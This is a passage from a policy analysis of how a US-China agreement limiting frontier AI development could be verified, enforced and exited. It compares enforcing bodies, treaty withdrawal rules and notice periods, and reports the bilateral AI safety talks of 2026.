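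The model is too optimistic about attribution, because every finding in it is true and public. An investigation adds to the response time, and a one-month delay moves the end of the agreement from month 18.9 to month 14.8, while a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. The model's monitoring costs also cover only resources and leave out the security risk of letting a rival inspect.

The finding that the window shrinks depends on fewer assumptions. The window shrinks in every variant Gan tests, because the model lets the stock of chips grow while AI development stands still. If a treaty also stopped both countries from adding computing power, the catch-up time in this model would stay constant.

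Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Two such countries could never begin an agreement at the basic monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. If the countries have equally capable AI, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not worth much.

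### Who would act on a finding

Proposals for AI agreements suggest several kinds of enforcing body. Each would need a different kind of trust from the states involved.

| Enforcing body | Its response | What states must trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | Restarts its own programme, imposes sanctions or leaves | Judge ambiguous evidence honestly and not invent a pretext |
| Coalition led by the main powers | Applies joint pressure, up to disrupting the project | Act against its own leading members as well as outsiders |
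| International agency | Reports a violation to governments | Protect confidential evidence and choose its targets fairly |
| Quorum of key holders | Withholds permission for chips to run | Never use that power for blackmail, and keep the keys safe |

A state that acts alone can respond fastest because it needs nobody else's vote. Gan's model uses this arrangement. Commitments help because each side can hold the other's hashes and check them without an intermediary. But if each state also decides alone what a failed replay means, a state that wants to leave the agreement can call an ordinary fault a violation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that if no hardware can stop a great power, its main reason to comply will be to avoid damaging its reputation. How much that damage matters depends partly on how much the state still gains from trading with the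 others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an agreement that relies on a coalition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. The draft prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

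The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Each would also run its own checks, so neither would have to rely on the coalition to verify the other's compliance. The coalition would respond to a dangerous project with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and its members could escalate to other means of disrupting the work. These measures seem better suited to a smaller state outside the agreement than to the United States or China. If the council's evidence implicated China, the United States would have to decide how to respond, and China's membership of the council would not make that decision easier.

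Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if existing chips stay in use, other states could have little time to stop a country that openly abandons the agreement. If the states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep safe uses of AI available and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement. They say this will does not exist yet.

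An international agency could investigate more neutrally. Wasil and colleagues use the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as models and stress that the agency would need strong technical expertise. They also suggest that it could give states a reason to join by sharing the benefits of safe AI with members, as those two agencies do in their own fields. A member that cheated could then lose those benefits even if nobody imposed sanctions.

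The agency would still depend on governments to act on its findings. One possible route is the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any measure against themselves. If the agency took two months to investigate and governments took two more to agree on a response, they would use four of the 5.74 months in Gan's example. States could shorten the delay by agreeing beforehand how to respond to each kind of finding.

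A quorum that licenses chips could respond without waiting for sanctions to work, but the secure hardware it needs does not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a cruder alternative. If every large group of AI chips is in a monitored facility, each facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, and inspectors can check that they stay off. This works even if nobody can tell what the chips were computing. But against a great power, it works only with that state's consent, because the switches and their guards are on its territory.

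### Leaving the agreement

A state that no longer wants to comply can cheat or withdraw. Finke compared the exit rules of major treaties on weapons and the environment. None of the treaties sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly cover what happens when one member wants to withdraw.

Under the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty if the treaty allows it or all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the state can leave only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee it, their consent depended on the original circumstances, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks this ground could apply to an AI agreement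 if a state outside it had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the former missile defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union have a more specific clause, which lets a member leave if it explains which extraordinary events made it do so. The clause has not prevented disputes, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

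Finke proposes four months' notice for AI because a state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips for a large training run and start building a data centre, and members should be free to respond by the time it is ready. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

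Four months is also less than the catch-up time of 5.74 months in Gan's example, but more than the 2.37 months available after a year if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. In either case, the warning is of little use if the departing state starts work on the day it gives notice. Inspections and challenges would have to continue until the notice period ends. The agreement could also require the state to open enough of its sealed records during those months to show that it complied until then. Otherwise, a state about to fail a check could leave without revealing the evidence.

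A fixed end date is the simplest alternative because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the remaining time to prepare for a race. The institute's draft would instead keep the limits until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Evidence for this might include a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, and broad agreement among experts that the methods work. Rival states could easily disagree about whether they had met such conditions.

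Finke recommends a mixture, in which the limits would run for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A great power is probably more likely to join an agreement it can lawfully leave, even though the right to leave makes the agreement easier to end.

### US-China talks in 2026

No government has proposed to enforce an AI agreement in any of these ways. The United States and China have so far concentrated on talks. In July, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described planned government talks on AI safety as one of the most important results of the May summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing. It warned that suspicions about access, verification and security could undermine the talks.

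On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House expected a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. China was also positive about the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

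Progress since then has been slow. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Apart from the unwritten understanding on military decisions, the talks produced no known limit on AI that anyone could verify. Trump said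 in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A working incident channel would be useful even without a treaty, because governments could practise explaining a technical failure to a suspicious rival. They would have to do this after any failed check. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a body in which the two sides would exchange warnings and also consult after an incident to review what happened. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The proposal adapts the format of an existing channel between the two countries' armed forces. If an agreement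 ever required hashes and replays, such a body could investigate disputes over them.

Researchers from both sides have also begun to work on verification together. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that supports international dialogue on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has 12 authors from Chinese and Western institutions. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. It groups the methods into those based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. It does not commit either government to anything, and Shih, Song and colleagues say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Each side would also need its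 own experts to judge whether the other's explanation of a failed check was believable.
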